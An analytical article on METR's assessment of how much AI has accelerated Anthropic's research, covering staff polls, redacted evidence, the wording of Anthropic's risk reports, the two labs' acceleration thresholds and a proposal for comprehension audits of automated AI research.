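The assessment's figure of an average 12-fold gain in productivity came from informal Slack polls, which staff answered in October by clicking on emoji. A few months earlier, staff had reported about half that gain for Claude Mythos 5 in the same kind of poll, according to The Indian Express.

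METR discounted the polls because people had put little effort into their answers and because an individual's gain is not the same as the company's. Slack also shows earlier reactions to everyone in the channel, which may have influenced later voters. METR also had tentative reasons to doubt the size of the gains that technical workers reported in its spring survey, where the median was a threefold increase in speed.

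Even if the figure of 12 were accurate, it would not establish how much faster the company's models were improving. The table converts several estimates of uplift into a pace of progress. One column uses the ratio in Anthropic's Mythos Preview system card, which implies that doubling the pace takes about a 40-fold uplift. The other uses the formula on Redwood Research's blog, which puts the required uplift at about 5.3-fold.

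| Estimate of uplift | Pace by Anthropic's ratio | Pace by Redwood Research's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5, Kwa's estimate for coding agents in mid-2026 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 6, staff polls on Mythos 5 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 12, staff polls in October 2026 | 1.6 | 2.9 |

For AI alone to have sped up progress 1.8 times, as METR estimated, the uplift would have to be about 4 by Redwood Research's formula or about 23 by Anthropic's ratio. The poll results fall between these two figures, so they are compatible with METR's conclusion but also with a much larger or smaller effect. METR said only that the surveys and interviews were "consistent with" a doubling caused by AI.

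### Reasons the estimate may be too high or too low

METR listed three reasons it might have overestimated the acceleration. uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* republished them in German.

- Causes other than AI may have contributed more to Anthropic's progress than METR allowed for. A burst of hiring, for example, raises the pace for a while but can't be repeated every year.
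- AECI concentrates on tasks with answers that a program can check, and those are the tasks on which AI agents improve fastest. OpenAI's logs suggest that models are much less reliable on ordinary requests.
- Anthropic's early growth, from 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow. Measured against a slow period, a return to a normal pace looks like an acceleration.

The slow start is the most serious of these for the headline figure, because that figure is a ratio and a slow start lowers its denominator. It is also consistent with Todd's observation that Anthropic had lagged behind its rivals on the index, and with the lower estimate of 1.4 for models from all developers. A focus on checkable tasks matters less to the claim about pace, which METR limited to well-specified tasks, but it matters a great deal for predicting when AI will choose research goals.

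METR also had three reasons to think that its estimate was too low. Some growth rates seemed to have risen again recently, automating more research tasks could speed up progress further, and AECI had at times grown more slowly than the models' effects in the real world. An outsider would most like to examine the possible recent rise, because a line fitted to a whole year hides any change within it. If progress ran at 1.5 times the old rate for the first six months and 2.3 times for the next six, the average would be 1.9, which understates how fast the company was moving by the end.

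The reasons for a lower figure mostly concern what has already happened, while two of the reasons for a higher one concern where the pace is heading. So Anthropic's speed-up over the past year may have been nearer 1.5 than 2, and the next year may still be faster.

### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any information that was not already public, and METR had the right to disclose that material had been removed and say whether its findings depended on it. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it added a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some of the redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they hide. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the redactions also kept METR from giving more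 detailed estimates of the acceleration.

According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. A reader with the full report might therefore be more convinced or less. thezvi reads the public assessment as the part of the argument that METR was allowed to make, and so takes the full case to be stronger. METR accepted that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

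McCandlish, who is also the officer responsible for Anthropic's safety policy, replied on the day of publication. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". According to ETV Bharat, which printed his post, he thought Anthropic had made the right decision on the redactions but was still weighing that decision. He did not dispute any particular finding. His agreement adds some weight to METR's conclusion, since he has seen the evidence, but as an executive preparing for a share offering he had reasons to welcome news of fast progress and to avoid a detailed argument.

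The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thezvi supported the idea. Legislators could then read the full report without showing it to Anthropic's rivals. If nobody leaked it, this would meet McCandlish's objection to publication.

Anthropic has since agreed to different terms in a separate arrangement with METR. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, as CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on 15 October. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can challenge them in public without revealing what they cover. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Other evaluators work under tighter terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit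 that works on biological risks, has narrowly limited access and needs approval to publish.

These terms won't remove the conflict between protecting intellectual property and assessing risk. A person familiar with earlier negotiations told Reuters that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. This is especially true of research acceleration, because the methods that speed up a company's research are also the best evidence of the speedup.

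### The second report: what Anthropic had said in August

On the same day, METR published its review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less confident in that assessment than before, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate and no longer registered improvements (Benzinga, 2026).

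METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

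Both phrases are true of 1.97, but a reader of "not yet by a factor of 2" can't tell whether the figure is 1.97 or 1.2. The difference matters because Anthropic's policy has a threshold at 2. In its review, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low but objected that the public version understated the acceleration. METR used the same private data for this review as for its larger assessment, so the two reports of 5 November do not independently confirm each other.

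The August statement also uses a different baseline from METR's 1.9. Anthropic compared its research with what it would have been without AI, whereas METR compared the present with the past. The two ratios would be equal only if progress without AI had kept its old pace. If progress would otherwise have slowed from 15 points a year to 12 because good ideas were getting scarce, 28.5 points a year would be 2.4 times as fast as without AI. If hiring alone would have raised the old pace to 18 points, the ratio would be only 1.6. Both ratios are reasonable measures of AI's contribution, but a company can pass a threshold on one and miss it on the other.

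### How outsiders responded

METR found a larger acceleration than many specialists had expected. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted that AI would speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi, who also noted that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. People who revise their earlier forecasts are more persuasive than those who find what they predicted. thezvi had predicted the acceleration and only slightly changed an already alarming view.

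Lorica, who writes about data and AI, thought the central finding was significant despite the redactions and the wide range, mainly because METR had found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration. The forecaster Peter Wildeford stressed that the acceleration is visible only with the unreleased models. He added that the companies apply far more computing power to their models than customers can, so outsiders would not have the same abilities even with access to the same models.

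Todd connected the assessment with Anthropic's automation index. He calculated that if the index's trend continued, Claude would lead the company's internal research by mid-2027, and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year. He thought this agreed with other methods. The agreement is weaker than it seems because the index and AECI both come from the same company over the same months, though the index measures how staff and AI divide the work and AECI measures how models perform on benchmarks. Neither measures the step from leading the work under supervision to doing it without people, which full automation would require.

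### Anthropic's threshold

Measuring acceleration is useful for safety if someone has decided beforehand what to do at a given value. According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, with automated research as a plausible cause. The table lists the 2026 estimates relevant to this threshold. The figures from the Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 system cards are as thezvi reported them.

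| Where the estimate appeared | Estimate | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview system card, April | 1.86 or 4.28 | Change in the AECI trend, depending on where it bends |
| August risk report, public version | Below 2 | Speed of research compared with no AI |
| August risk report, private version | Just below 2; 1.97 on METR's calculation | Central estimate, and one leading indicator |
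| Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5 | Speed-up of progress |
| Haiku 5.5 system card, by early November | About 1.7 | Speed-up of progress, on released and some internal evidence |
| METR, November | 1.9 from AECI; about 2 overall | Pace since October 2025 compared with the period before |

The rows don't form a trend. September's "at least 1.5" is a lower limit, so it doesn't mean that progress had slowed since August's 1.97. From the summer onward, though, every estimate was close enough to 2 that the answer depended on the definition used.

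Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from its report and Anthropic's policy that the company had probably already crossed the threshold. Her conclusion is well supported on the question of cause, since the policy requires only that automation be a plausible cause and METR thinks it is the main one. The 80% figure would be decisive only under a much stricter rule that counted just the part of the speed-up due to AI, in which case 1.8 would fall just short.

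The pace is more open to dispute. METR's baseline is Anthropic's average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, but the threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. The fastest rate can't be lower than the average over the same period, and it may be higher. If Anthropic had once sustained 18 points a year, today's 28.5 points would be only 1.6 times as fast. METR is also concerned that the company's early growth was unusually slow, which would make the speedup look larger. In its review of the August report, METR called it "plausible" that the models of mid-July had crossed the early-warning threshold, a more cautious word than Cotra's.

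The level of certainty required before acting matters as much as the baseline. METR's interval for the AECI estimate runs from about four-fifths of the central figure to about one and a half times it. If later intervals had the same proportions, a rule that required action only when the whole interval was above 2 would take effect at an estimate of about 2.5, while one that required action as soon as the interval included 2 would take effect at about 1.4. Depending on the rule, the same threshold could have bound Anthropic since at least September, or not until its progress had become much faster than METR found. The second rule makes more sense for an early warning, because a company that waits for near certainty will have spent the intervening months using its models to build better ones.

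McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including its position relative to the policy and new safety measures. To resolve the disagreement with Cotra, Anthropic would have to specify in that analysis the baseline rate and how confident it must be before it counts the threshold as crossed.

### OpenAI's higher bar

OpenAI's most serious threshold is much further away. Its Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches the Critical level when it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or when it lets the company make a generation's improvement, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time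 needed in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months.

OpenAI's condition of a fifth of the time amounts to a fivefold acceleration, while Anthropic's is twofold. If a generation is a fixed number of points on a capability index, a company that used to gain 15 points a year would meet Anthropic's condition at 30 points a year and OpenAI's at 75. METR's findings at Anthropic would put a company near Anthropic's threshold and far from OpenAI's. The thresholds differ because OpenAI's Critical level describes something close to full automation, whereas Anthropic's is supposed to give warning while people still do a large part of the work.

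The High level comes earlier, but it is hard to measure. It compares a model with an imaginary human assistant, and the obvious way to judge that is to ask the staff, whose answers are unreliable in the same ways as the Slack polls. The superhuman scientist in the Critical level is also hard to measure, because there is no direct human comparison for its best work. OpenAI's fivefold condition is easier to measure because it refers to time, which a company can count, although the company would have to decide what counts as a generation.

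### Whether any number can mark the limit

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* raises a more basic objection to all such measures, that nobody has established what value indicates excessive risk. The paper, by Ronald Bodkin, Bahrad Sokhansanj and Gillian Hadfield, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI publish code output, task success rates and the share of research that AI leads, but neither has proposed a value at which any of these would trigger limits. Claude's share of research could rise from 26% to 60% without obliging Anthropic to do anything.

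They also cite interviews with 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk, but many doubted that anyone could define an effective red line for it. One argued that the more concrete a line is, the less it has to do with the intelligence explosion that people worry about. Anthropic's twofold threshold illustrates the problem, because it can be roughly measured but nothing in particular becomes dangerous when the ratio passes from 1.9 to 2.1.

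The objection is strongest against usage figures, which describe a way of working, and weaker against a measure of pace. Faster progress leaves less time for safety testing, so a threshold could be set at the fastest pace that still lets a company finish testing each model before the next arrives. Suppose a company needs three months to test each model, and its models used to come six months apart. Its tests can keep up until models come twice as fast. If it needed only six weeks, they could keep up until models came four times as fast. The threshold would therefore differ between companies.

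Bodkin and colleagues propose to test human understanding instead. In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a recent contribution, such as a change to a training recipe, and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. The team must thoroughly understand the contribution's design, behaviour and process and be familiar with the main findings. They don't have to explain the model's behaviour more deeply than the industry can. If the team fails, work on the contribution and any release that depends on it stop until the team has fixed the problem. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release models.

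The audits would address a change in how the companies work. The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam has said that he barely looks at raw code any more, and an Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they "don't understand why". An audit also gives a clear verdict, so a company isn't left debating whether a measurement of 1.97 falls short of a threshold of 2.

However, an audit of understanding doesn't measure acceleration. A company could progress three times as fast as before and pass every audit, or fail one while AI contributed almost nothing. The auditors would also have to judge how much understanding is adequate, so this check would rely on an arbitrary threshold too. Measuring acceleration would help detect a pace that leaves too little time to respond, while auditing understanding would help detect research that nobody at the company can explain.

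Limits on the inputs to AI research would not require measuring how much AI speeds it up. Bodkin and colleagues mention a proposal by Eli Lifland and colleagues to cap the computing power that goes to capabilities research and to impose a delay before a company may use a new model in AI research. A delay would be simple to check, since a company knows the day its staff got access to each model, and METR has already used that date. It would also slow the feedback from each model to the next, whether AI caused 80% of the acceleration or 20%. Companies whose models help their research most would lose the most from a delay, and the losses would include safety research unless the rule exempted it.
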